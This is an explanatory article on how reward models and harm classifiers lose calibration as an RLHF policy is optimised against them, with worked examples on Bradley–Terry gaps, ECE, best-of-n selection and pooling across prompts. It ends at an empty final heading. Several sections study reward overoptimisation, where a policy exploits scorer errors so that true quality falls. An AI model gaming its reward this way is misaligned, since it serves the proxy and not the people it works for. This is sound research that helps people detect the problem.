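# Calibration of reward models and harm classifiers as the optimised policy changes

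## What do reward and harm scores mean, and how does optimisation change what they judge?

Reward models and harm classifiers are machine-learning models that score text. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and outputs a number meant to track how much people like the response. A harm classifier, also called a guard model, outputs the probability that a prompt or response is unsafe. Developers use reward models to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and use harm classifiers to filter their inputs and outputs. A scorer is calibrated when its probabilities match how often the thing it predicts happens. Developers fit a scorer on one collection of texts and then use it to change a language model, which afterwards produces different texts. A scorer that was calibrated on the original texts may not be calibrated on the new ones.

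Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large body of text, then fine-tune it on demonstrations of good answers. They use the reward model in the next stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers call the language model a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible response to a given prompt. The reference policy is the model as it was before RLHF.

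### From a comparison to a score

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) illustrates the process with a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries on the responses of 21 language models. Asked who the South African president is, Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change and a recent source is worth checking. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

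For training purposes that preference is the whole label. It contains no number for either answer, so getting to a number takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden positive strength s, and the probability that people prefer response 1 to response 2 is s₁ / (s₁ + s₂). Write each strength as s = exp(r), where the score r can be any number, and divide top and bottom by exp(r₁):

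P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer a score of 1.8 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The gap is 1.4 and σ(1.4) is 0.80, so the model predicts that about 80 of 100 annotators would prefer the Ramaphosa answer.

The reward model is usually itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the last token into one number. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which shares its title with the survey by Liu, Shi and Sun, derives the training loss by maximum likelihood. For each pair the loss is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and training lowers its average over the dataset. In the example the loss is −log 0.80, or 0.22. Had the annotator picked the Zuma answer,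 it would have been about 1.6, and training would have pushed the two scores towards each other. (The loss also keeps falling as a correct gap widens, with consequences for confidence.)

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, express the same assumption by saying that the score gap equals the log-odds of the preference. In principle, every pair therefore has a correct gap. If a pair splits annotators 75 to 25, the correct gap is log 3, about 1.1. A wider gap is overconfident because it implies a probability more extreme than the observed 75%. Such splits are common. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators agreed only 73% of the time about answers to general instructions.

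Adding 100 to every score gives the two answers 101.8 and 100.4, but the gap is still 1.4, so neither the probability nor the loss changes. Preference data therefore cannot determine the zero point of the scale. The zero point can even differ between prompts, because the two responses in a comparison share a prompt and any constant added for that prompt cancels. So a score of 1.8 is not a probability of anything, and the training data give no basis for comparing it with a score of 1.2 on another prompt. A score implies a probability only relative to a second response, although the textbook at one point describes a reward model's output as the probability that a text is of high quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had to remove the arbitrary constant before comparing reward models, so they shifted each model's scores to make the average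 for the initial policy 0.

Doubling both scores, however, widens the gap from 1.4 to 2.8, which the sigmoid turns into 0.94. The order of the two answers stays the same, but the model now predicts that 94 annotators in 100 will prefer the higher-scoring one, up from 80. A reward model's confidence therefore depends on the scale of its scores.

### A probability for a single text

A harm classifier needs no second text. Many guard models are language models with an instruction to answer "safe" or "unsafe", and Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, set out how to get a probability from them. Take the model's raw outputs (logits) z for the two answer words and renormalise over that pair:

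p(unsafe) = exp(z_unsafe) / (exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)) = σ(z_unsafe − z_safe)

The harm score is also the sigmoid of a difference, but between the logits of two labels for the same text. A difference of zero has a fixed meaning, since equal logits give a score of exactly 0.5. The text can be a user's prompt or a model's response with the prompt as context. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) computes its score the same way from "Yes" and "No", with two adjustable constants for temperature and smoothing. However, Liu, Huang and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study because those services' scores cannot simply be interpreted as probabilities.

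To act on the probability, a developer sets a threshold. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) flags a text if p(unsafe) is at least τ, which the operator chooses. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla prompts, uses a threshold of 0.43, chosen by trying values on a development set of 348 examples. It keeps 0.35 as an alternative that catches more unsafe prompts but raises more false alarms. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) outputs a probability after every token of a response, so a single threshold would flag responses for isolated spikes in probability. It instead flags a response if one token clears a high threshold or two in a row clear a lower one.

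*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives the standard decision-theory rule for setting a threshold. If a wrong action loses c and a right one gains b, act when the probability of being right is at least c / (c + b). For example, if blocking a harmless text loses 1 and blocking a harmful one gains 3, the threshold is 0.25. The rule is sound, but it can lead to bad decisions when the probabilities are wrong. If only 10% of the texts with a stated probability of 0.25 are harmful, blocking them gains 0.1 × 3 and loses 0.9 × 1, an average net loss of 0.6 per text.

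### Calibration and how to measure it

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition. Among 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct, and the same should hold at every other level of confidence. For a harm classifier this means that 80% of the texts with a stated probability of 0.8 are unsafe. For a reward model it means that people prefer the first response in 80% of the pairs where σ(r₁ − r₂) is 0.8. The probability in the formal definition is over a joint distribution of inputs and labels, so calibration belongs to a scorer and a population of texts together. The same scorer can be calibrated on one population and badly off on another. (Whether a language model's stated confidence in its own answers is calibrated is a different question, which *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) takes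 up.)

A reliability diagram makes the comparison visible. Sort the predictions into bins by stated probability, and plot the observed frequency in each bin against the mean stated probability. A calibrated scorer follows the diagonal, while overconfidence at the high end shows up as points below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number: the average distance from the diagonal, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases. Here is an invented harm classifier on 100 texts:

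| Bin | Texts | Mean stated probability | Unsafe texts | Observed frequency | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Middle | 20 | 0.50 | 9 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| High | 30 | 0.90 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.10, roughly the level above which Liu, Huang and colleagues call calibration poor. Most of this error comes from the high bin, where the classifier's score of 0.90 should have been 0.70.

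For reward models, the diagram is meaningless if every test pair lists the winner first, because the observed frequency is then 1 in every bin. Shen and colleagues avoid this by entering each pair twice, once in each order, with the label reversed the second time.

A well-known weakness of ECE is that a classifier can have an ECE of zero without being able to distinguish safe texts from unsafe ones. In the table, 38 of the 100 texts are unsafe. A rule that outputs 0.38 for every text would have zero ECE, because all 100 cases fall in one bin where the stated probability and the observed frequency are both 0.38. Similarly, a reward model that gives every response the same score outputs 0.5 for every pair. Its ECE is also zero when each pair is entered in both orders, because exactly half the labels are then positive. A milder case occurred in real data when Shen and colleagues flipped 30%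 of the preference labels in UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The ECE of a reward model trained on the altered data fell from 0.183 to 0.086 because the noise moved the predictions towards 0.5. Its accuracy did not improve, and across their models accuracy dropped to between 93% and 95% of its former level.

The Brier score is one of two other measures that capture what ECE misses. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A forecaster minimises it in expectation only by reporting the true probability. In Roitman's example, the true probability is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, while reporting 0.9 or 0.5 gives 0.25. If every text in a bin has the bin's mean probability, the classifier in the table above has a Brier score of 0.194. The constant rule scores 0.236, so the miscalibrated classifier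 does better than the perfectly calibrated rule, as it surely should.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only ranking. It is the probability that a random unsafe text scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counting half. The classifier in the table has an AUROC of 0.77, and the constant rule has 0.5, the same as random guessing. Replacing the classifier's three probabilities with the observed frequencies, 0.16, 0.45 and 0.70, reduces its ECE to zero but leaves its AUROC at 0.77, because the order of the texts doesn't change. A good AUROC is therefore not evidence of good calibration.

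### How a score changes the policy

Developers use a reward score to steer a policy in two main ways. One is to train the policy on the KL-regularised objective:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses y to prompts x. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, measured by KL divergence. This is the average, over the new policy's responses, of the log of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy. KL divergence is measured in nats, and the coefficient β sets the penalty per nat. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) expresses the same trade-off by maximising the score subject to a cap on the KL divergence. Both versions limit the divergence because the score is only a proxy for what people want, and raising it far enough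 eventually makes the true reward fall, which is called overoptimisation.

Liu, Shi and Sun write out the exact solution to this objective. The best policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. In the South African president example, if the reference policy gives the Zuma answer 70% of the time and the Ramaphosa answer 30%, a score gap of 1.4 with β = 0.5 raises the odds of the Ramaphosa answer by a factor of exp(2.8), about 16, and its share goes from 30% to 88%. A constant added to both scores would again cancel. Real training only approximates this optimum, through many small updates with an algorithm such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO).

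Best-of-n sampling, the other method, doesn't change the model's weights. It draws n responses, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With n = 4, the Ramaphosa answer wins unless all four draws are Zuma answers, so its share rises to 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. Gao and colleagues calculate the resulting KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, which holds when no two responses tie. The divergence grows slowly with n, from about 1.8 nats at n = 16 to 6 at n = 1,000 and 10 at n = 60,000. Either method can also use a harm classifier as it would a reward model, for instance if a developer subtracts the classifier's unsafe probability from the reward.

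Either method changes the texts that the scorer must then judge. Policy-induced shift is the change in scored texts caused by optimising the policy against the score. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, define two populations of prompts and responses. The reward model is trained on prompts from a labelling set and responses from the reference policy or a mixture of earlier policies. It then scores prompts from wherever the policy is in use, with responses from the current policy. Tang and colleagues bound the distance between the two populations by a product of two factors, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses. Only the response factor depends on the policy's parameters.

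The factor for prompts covers the shifts that any deployed classifier faces, such as new users arriving or people starting to write in another language. These shifts do not depend on the scorer's outputs. A developer who expects Bangla users can collect and label Bangla prompts beforehand. Policy-induced shift is harder to prepare for, because the optimised policy's responses do not exist until optimisation has produced the policy. It also begins almost at once. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the training data typically match the policy only at the first update.

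The shift also favours high-scoring responses. Suppose the reference policy produces a response once in 10,000 tries, and it scores 5 points above all the others. At β = 0.5 the optimal policy multiplies its odds by exp(10), about 22,000, and it becomes 69% of the output. A labelling set of a few thousand pairs might not contain any examples of it. This is the improvement the developer wanted if the high score is deserved, but if the score is a mistake, the policy now produces the mistake most of the time. A test on the old responses would hardly show which is the case, which is why *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) measures the reward on-policy, meaning on the policy's own responses as it changes during training. The reward stayed calibrated in that experiment, which used questions with an answer key, so the shift does not always cause miscalibration.

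## Why do Bradley–Terry reward models become overconfident?

A Bradley–Terry reward model has to learn how strongly people prefer one response to another, but it is usually trained on hard labels, which record only which response won. Some developers ask one annotator about each pair. Others ask several and keep only the majority's choice, which *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) describes as typical. A pair that splits annotators 51 to 49 can therefore get the same label as one that splits them 99 to 1, although the correct score gaps are 0.04 and 4.6.

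### How hard labels widen the gaps

The loss for a pair, −log σ(gap), treats the label as a certainty. As *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (2024) points out, this sets the target probability to 1, which the sigmoid reaches only when the gap is infinite. Here is what three gaps imply:

| Score gap | Implied probability | Loss if the label agrees | Loss if it disagrees | Average loss if 75% of labels agree |
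|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.80 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 6.00 | 1.50 |

When the rewards of two responses differ by 1, the model predicts that 27 annotators in 100 would prefer the lower-scored response. At a difference of 3 it predicts about 5 in 100, and at 6 it predicts 1 in 400.

Suppose annotators split 75 to 25 on some pair. If the training set held 100 labels for that pair, the average loss, shown in the last column, would be lowest at the correct gap of 1.1. With a single label that agrees with the majority, only the third column applies, and the loss is lower at a gap of 6 than at a gap of 1. Training keeps widening the gap, but more and more slowly, because the size of the gradient is 1 − σ(gap), which falls from 0.27 at a gap of 1 to 0.002 at a gap of 6.

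For this to happen across a whole dataset, the model must also be able to score the labelled winner above the loser in every training pair. If it can, each doubling of its scores lowers the loss on every pair. A model with few parameters usually can't fit every label, because it has to give similar pairs similar score gaps. When the labels on those pairs conflict, the loss on the pairs it gets wrong stops the gaps from growing. A large language model has enough parameters to memorise individual pairs, including those where the annotator's choice was a fluke.

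Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, describe a case with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first response with the second 1,000 times, enough to estimate the difference between their scores well, but compares the first with the third only once. If the first response wins that one comparison, which has probability σ(1), or 0.73, the best-fitting difference between its score and the third's is plus infinity. If it loses, the best-fitting difference is minus infinity, and a policy that maximises the fitted score without a KL penalty always gives the third response. They also prove that more data need not help if some responses remain rare. For any dataset size above 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem in which the loss on new comparisons is arbitrarily large with probability at least 9%.

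Most pairs in a real preference dataset appear only once, like the rare comparison in this example. Zhu and colleagues use the example to explain why a reward model's loss on test data can start to rise after one pass through the training data. The last column of the table shows the same pattern. On pairs that split 75 to 25, a gap of 6 has an average loss of 1.50, compared with 0.69 for a 50–50 prediction. Developers therefore often stop after one pass. That keeps the gaps finite, but their size then depends partly on the learning rate and the number of steps. Some researchers change the loss instead. For example, *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a penalty that keeps the best-fitting gap finite.

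*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated scores converge to the true ones up to a constant, so a Bradley–Terry model need not be overconfident. The error bound has p(1 − p) in its denominator, where p lies between the true and estimated preference probabilities. This product is 0.25 for an evenly split pair and about 0.01 for a 99% preference, so the guarantee is weakest for pairs with the widest score gaps.

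*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-3.2-3B reward models trained on the majority's choice (hard labels) with ones trained on the share of votes. Hard labels produced wider gaps between the rewards for the two responses. With PersonalLLM, a dataset of split preferences, hard labels gave a worse Brier score on the public benchmark RewardBench (0.245 against 0.209). With MultiPref, which has four human annotators per pair, they gave a better score on RewardBench (0.194 against 0.209) but a much worse one on a second benchmark, PPE-P (0.295 against 0.236). Answering 0.5 for every PPE-P pair would have scored 0.25, better than the hard-label model. Both MultiPref models chose the right response less than 60% of the time on PPE-P, compared with over 70% on RewardBench, and overconfidence raises the Brier score more when a model is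 often wrong.

Fang and colleagues then optimised a small policy against the MultiPref reward models, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. The two models did about equally well in best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. In PPO training, which also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, the policy trained on the hard-label model's scores quickly got worse.

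### Gaps on unfamiliar responses

The loss covers only the training pairs, so the score of an unfamiliar response depends on how the network extends the patterns it found in them. Suppose a reward model has learned to add 1.5 points for each supporting detail, and the responses in its training pairs differ by at most two details. The largest score gap in training is 3, which implies a 0.95 probability that people prefer the more detailed response. If the policy learns to give four more details than the reference response, the gap grows to 6 and the implied probability rises to 0.998. No annotator has compared responses that differ by this much, and people may well dislike further detail after the third.

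Even with unlimited data, a Bradley–Terry model can also be miscalibrated because its score gaps must add up. If people prefer A to B 75% of the time and B to C 75% of the time, each gap is 1.1, so the gap between A and C must be 2.2 and the model predicts that 90% prefer A to C. If only 75% do, no set of scores fits all three pairs, and the best compromise depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the best-fitting reward depends on the policy that produced the responses. The scores that best fit the reference policy may therefore not be the best fit for its successor.

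### Measurements on shifted text

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) measured calibration on unfamiliar text. A year later, Shen and colleagues found no other earlier work that had measured the calibration of reward models. LeVine and colleagues tested one model, OpenAssistant's version of DeBERTa-v3-large, on a dataset in which each prompt is a text and each response is a summary of it. To make the text unfamiliar, they translated the prompts, the summaries or both from English into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages.

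| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Calibration was already poor on familiar English text. Translated responses made it worse, while translated prompts made it slightly better. If all the errors were towards overconfidence, the ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, which gives a rough average confidence of 87% on the English text. With translated responses, confidence was still about 86% although accuracy had fallen by almost seven points, which would explain the worse calibration. With translated prompts, confidence fell to about 81% while accuracy fell by only two points, so the gap between them narrowed.

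Translation is an all-or-nothing change, so LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with a probability they could vary. Changes to the prompts again had little effect on calibration. When they changed a small share of the words in the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence and the model became more overconfident. With heavier changes, confidence dropped sharply, moving closer to accuracy, and calibration became better than on the original text. But a reward model has little basis for choosing between two responses made up largely of random words, so good calibration there may only mean that it predicts probabilities near 50%. LeVine and colleagues also doubt that the original preference labels still apply to such text.

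The mildly changed responses are probably the better guide to RLHF. The KL penalty keeps a policy near the reference policy, so its responses usually stay fluent and on topic while their length, tone or level of detail changes. In LeVine and colleagues' experiment, translation had about the same effect as changing 15% of the words, and with a shift of that size the reward model was wrong more often but not much less confident.

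The comparison is loose, however. LeVine and colleagues do not claim that random word changes represent any real shift, and they made both the word changes and the translations without using the reward model's scores. Optimisation uses those scores and favours responses that the model overrates, so overconfidence could be worse for an optimised policy than for translated text at a similar distance. Optimisation could also lead a policy to rare nonsense that scores highly, and the good average calibration on random words would not protect against this.

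In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) tested Bradley–Terry models from the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where a reward model has to pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and staying on topic, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that one small slip can ruin an answer in the last two categories, which makes confidence a poorer guide to correctness. The benchmark is a fixed set of responses, so the results can't show what happens as a policy changes.

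Research on process reward models comes closer to that question. These models estimate the chance that a partly written solution will lead to the right answer. In *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), the same models scored solutions from several language models and mostly overestimated the chance of success. The overestimates were larger for weaker language models and on harder competition problems. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern across six language models, with particularly large gains from recalibration for the weakest ones. Process reward models are not Bradley–Terry models, so hard preference labels do not explain these errors. But the results show that a scorer's calibration can depend on which policy wrote the text, even when the problems stay the same.

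### Why noisier labels lowered calibration error

If hard labels cause overconfidence because no other labels contradict them, adding contradictory labels should reduce it. In an experiment by Shen and colleagues, flipping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback roughly halved the reward model's ECE, which is consistent with this explanation.

The arithmetic of flipping labels explains much of the result. If a share q of annotators prefers a response, flipping 30% of labels at random changes the share of labels favouring it to 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.4q. A 95% preference becomes 68%, and the correct reward gap shrinks from 2.9 to 0.75. Even a unanimous preference becomes 70%. The new share is above one half exactly when the old one was, so the two responses keep their order. This helps explain why accuracy stayed roughly stable in most of the experiments until Shen and colleagues had flipped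 30% to 40% of the labels. The experiments covered four datasets and models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. However, one model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, kept only 79% of its accuracy when 30% of the labels were flipped.

The noisy model's ECE was most likely lower because two errors partly cancelled. Training had made the reward gaps too wide, and the label noise narrowed them. The lower ECE does not show that the model had learned how annotators really split, because Shen and colleagues measured it on RewardBench, whose labels they had not flipped. A model that perfectly matched its noisy training labels would never state a probability above 0.70, so it would be underconfident wherever people clearly agree.

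### Calibration to annotators who disagree

Most real disagreement between annotators doesn't come from mistakes such as flipped labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the individual votes in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, another dataset with several annotators per pair. Annotators disagreed on which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, excluding cases with only ties and slight preferences. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters such as length, complexity or an unclear request. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. People differ on how long an answer they want to such a question.

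Ideally, a reward model would give a small reward gap to pairs on which annotators split. Zhang and colleagues found that Bradley–Terry models gave these pairs about as large a gap as pairs on which annotators agreed. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a large public reward model, gave its preferred response an average probability of 0.84 when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.76 when most of them called the pair a tie. When Zhang and colleagues used small gaps to identify split pairs, Bradley–Terry models had an AUROC between 0.44 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing.

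Hard majority labels can't be the whole explanation, because training on every individual vote did not solve the problem. On MultiPref, it lowered the average probability for agreed pairs from 0.79 to 0.67, but the AUROC for finding split pairs also fell, from 0.458 to 0.438. The score gaps shrank but were no better at identifying split pairs, and no single rescaling of the scores could fix that.

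Overconfidence may be easier to correct in classifiers of single texts. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) describes an overconfident classifier of cyberbullying severity, trained on comments with five labels each. A 12-parameter correction brought its probabilities almost as close to the annotators' votes as training on those votes did (distances of 0.233 and 0.228), so its original outputs must have contained a good deal of information about the annotators' disagreement.

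When annotators disagree about a pair of responses, whether a model is calibrated depends on what its probability is meant to predict. If 62% of annotators prefer the first response, the right probability is 0.62 when the target is the share of annotators and 1 when it is the majority's choice. ECE is normally computed against majority labels, and *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) notes that a model that correctly reports the 62% share then counts as underconfident. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes a trade-off between the two targets as expected. The share is the natural target for a Bradley–Terry model, which is supposed to predict how often people choose each response, but a developer enforcing a written safety rule might reasonably prefer the majority's verdict or an expert's.

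Even a correct probability of 0.5 can mean either that everyone finds two responses about equally good or that half of the annotators strongly prefer each one. Fang and colleagues try to distinguish these cases by giving each response a variance as well as an average score. Comparisons alone cannot determine both, because doubling all the averages and standard deviations leaves every preference probability unchanged. Fang and colleagues therefore add labels for whether a response clears a low and a high quality threshold. The method improved the Brier score in most of their tests, though the labels came from other AI models, so some of the gain may be due to the extra information.

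Halpern and colleagues replace the single reward model with a weighted group of them. The group is pairwise calibrated if, for each pair of responses, the weighted share of models that score one response higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. They measure the error as the average squared difference between the two shares, over pairs sampled from the policy before optimisation. A group that is calibrated on those pairs may therefore be miscalibrated on the optimised policy's responses.

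On a pair that splits people 70 to 30, a single model that votes outright for one side has a squared error of at least 0.09. Groups of two to four models did better than the best possible single voter on all four datasets that Halpern and colleagues tested. This is a low bar for a Bradley–Terry model, which could in principle report 0.70 through the gap between its two reward scores. The human votes are also a rough measure, because with four annotators per pair, chance alone would give a perfect group an average squared error of about 0.05 on such pairs.

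A calibrated reward model also doesn't guarantee a policy that reflects how people are divided. If annotators split 60 to 40 between two responses, the correct reward gap is 0.41. If the reference policy gives each response half the time, optimising with β = 1 reproduces the 60–40 split, but with β = 0.1 the policy gives the majority's favourite 98% of the time. Halpern and colleagues propose training a separate policy for each reward model in the group, then offering several answers or choosing among the policies. On highly contested or sensitive issues, however, they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than reproducing the split among annotators.

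## Why can a score that was calibrated before optimisation mislead afterwards?

For a single prompt, exact KL-regularised optimisation and best-of-n sampling change how often each score occurs, but not how likely a response with that score is to be good. If 80% of the reference policy's responses with a score of 0.80 are good, then 80% of the optimised policy's responses with that score are good too.

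### Quality at a given score

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves that only one policy maximises the KL-regularised objective, namely the reference policy reweighted by exp(r/β). He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, write out what this reweighting does to any two responses:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β)

If the two scores are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio stays as it was. Say the reference policy has ten equally likely responses with a score of 0.80, of which eight are good. Optimisation might make all ten of them five times as common, but eight in ten would still be good:

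P*(good | score = s) = P_ref(good | score = s)

Best-of-n sampling has the same property because it compares only scores. When a response with a score of 0.80 wins, it is a random draw from the reference policy's responses with that score. *Lost in the Funnel* (2026) gives the general condition that selection depends only on the score and on chance unrelated to quality. *On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* (2012) had already used the idea for online advertising, where the score is the predicted probability that a user clicks on an ad.

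This condition is easy to break by accident. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) studies policies that also raise each reference probability to a power α. When α is above 1, this acts like lowering the sampling temperature. With α = 2, two equal-scoring responses whose odds were 4 to 1 end up at 16 to 1. If the more common response is the worse one, quality at that score falls.

### A worked example

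Suppose a scorer outputs the probability that a response is good. For one prompt, 90% of the reference policy's responses score 0.50 and half of them are good. Another 9% score 0.80, and 80% of those are good. The last 1% score 0.99, but only 40% of them are good.

The scorer is exactly right about 99% of responses and wrong by 0.59 about the rest, so its ECE is 0.01 × 0.59, or 0.6%. Most developers would be delighted with that. Here is what best-of-n sampling does to it:

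| n | Winner scores 0.50 | Winner scores 0.80 | Winner scores 0.99 | Mean score | Share good | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 35% | 56% | 10% | 0.71 | 0.66 | 5.6% |
| 22 | 10% | 70% | 20% | 0.81 | 0.69 | 12% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 63% | 0.92 | 0.55 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.99 | 0.40 | 59% |

As n increases, the mean score keeps rising, but true quality peaks at n = 22 and then falls. From n = 115 onwards, the selected response is worse on average than one picked at random. In every row, only 40% of the responses scoring 0.99 are good, so the scorer was overrating these responses from the start, and selection made them common.

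Calibration can fail after optimisation for three reasons. The scorer may already make errors in a rare, high-scoring region that the calibration data barely covered. Developers usually measure calibration over many prompts together. A trained policy may also give responses that the reference policy almost never would.

### Errors in the rare high-scoring region

In the example, if a developer labels 200 of the reference policy's responses, on average about two will have a score of 0.99, and there is a 13% chance that none will. Reweighting the labelled responses to resemble the winners of best-of-100 would not help much, because those two or so responses would then carry 63% of the weight. Conformal methods also run into this problem.

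In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) construct a case in which even unlimited data does not help. A decision-maker picks a number t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line until t is near 1, then drops steeply to zero. If the outcome peaks at 100 when t = 0.99, the best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of 99.5 and a typical error of less than 6 points, because it is badly wrong only on the last 1% of the range. But an optimiser that maximises the line's prediction picks t = 1, where the line predicts 99.5 and the true outcome is 0.

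Training a second model on separate data to check the first does not help here, because with unlimited data both models would fit the same line and predict 99.5. By analogy, a developer who grades a policy with a second reward model learns little if the two reward models share their mistakes.

Bastani and colleagues call their model well calibrated, but that is true only on average, and an ECE of 0.6% is likewise an average. At the prediction that matters for the optimisation, the model is as wrong as it could be. Treating average calibration as evidence of accuracy at that prediction seems to be common. They found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that fitted a model to data and used it to choose better decisions. Of these, 53 measured the improvement with a fitted model, and seven of the 53 defended their results by pointing to calibration. Bastani and colleagues also simulated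 assigning refugees to cities, with the simulation designed so that no assignment could beat a random one. The usual method still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%.

### Pooling over prompts

Suppose a developer measures calibration on two prompts, an easy factual question and a hard mathematics problem. For each prompt, 10% of responses score 0.80. Among the responses with that score, 95% of those to the factual question are good, as are 65% of those to the mathematics problem. Together, 80% are good, so the scorer looks perfectly calibrated at 0.80. Another 10% of responses to the factual question score higher, but no response to the mathematics problem does.

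Under best-of-20 selection, the winner for the factual question scores 0.80 only 11% of the time, because the 20 samples usually include a higher-scoring response. For the mathematics problem, the figure is 88%. Answers to the mathematics problem therefore make up 89% of the winners that score 0.80, and only 68% of the winners with that score are good. This happens because selection changed the mix of prompts at 0.80, even though the quality of responses with that score stayed the same for each prompt. KL-regularised training can have the same effect, because the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 differs between prompts.

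*On Calibrated Predictions for Auction Selection Mechanisms* describes the same problem with search queries and advertisers' bids, and gives a condition that rules it out. Once the score is known, the query and the bid must provide no further information about the average click rate. The equivalent condition for language models, that a score of 0.80 means the same thing for every prompt, is hard to meet.

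Selection can make a calibrated score too low or too high. According to *Lost in the Funnel*, if a score was calibrated before selection, its average error on the selected items equals the covariance between selection and the scorer's residual (the outcome minus the score), divided by the share of items selected. In its example, 1,000 items each have a score of 0.10, and 100 of them are positive. A selector keeps 200 items, including 40 of the positives, so the positive rate among them is 0.20 and the score is now too low. The selector evidently used information about the outcomes that the score didn't include. In the two-prompt example, the covariance is negative because best-of-20 favours the prompt whose responses are scored too high.

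A reward model's calibration can mislead even on one prompt, because the calibration check pools pairs of responses of different quality. Developers check whether a given score gap predicts the right share of preferences, but a gap of 1 can separate two mediocre responses or two excellent ones. If the reward model is better at telling mediocre responses apart than excellent ones, its score gaps become less reliable as selection removes the mediocre responses.

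If a scorer gave the exact probability of a good outcome for each prompt and response, its scores would stay calibrated under any selection based on the same information, as *Lost in the Funnel* shows. The calibration that developers measure is much weaker, because errors on different prompts can cancel.

### Responses that the reference policy almost never gave

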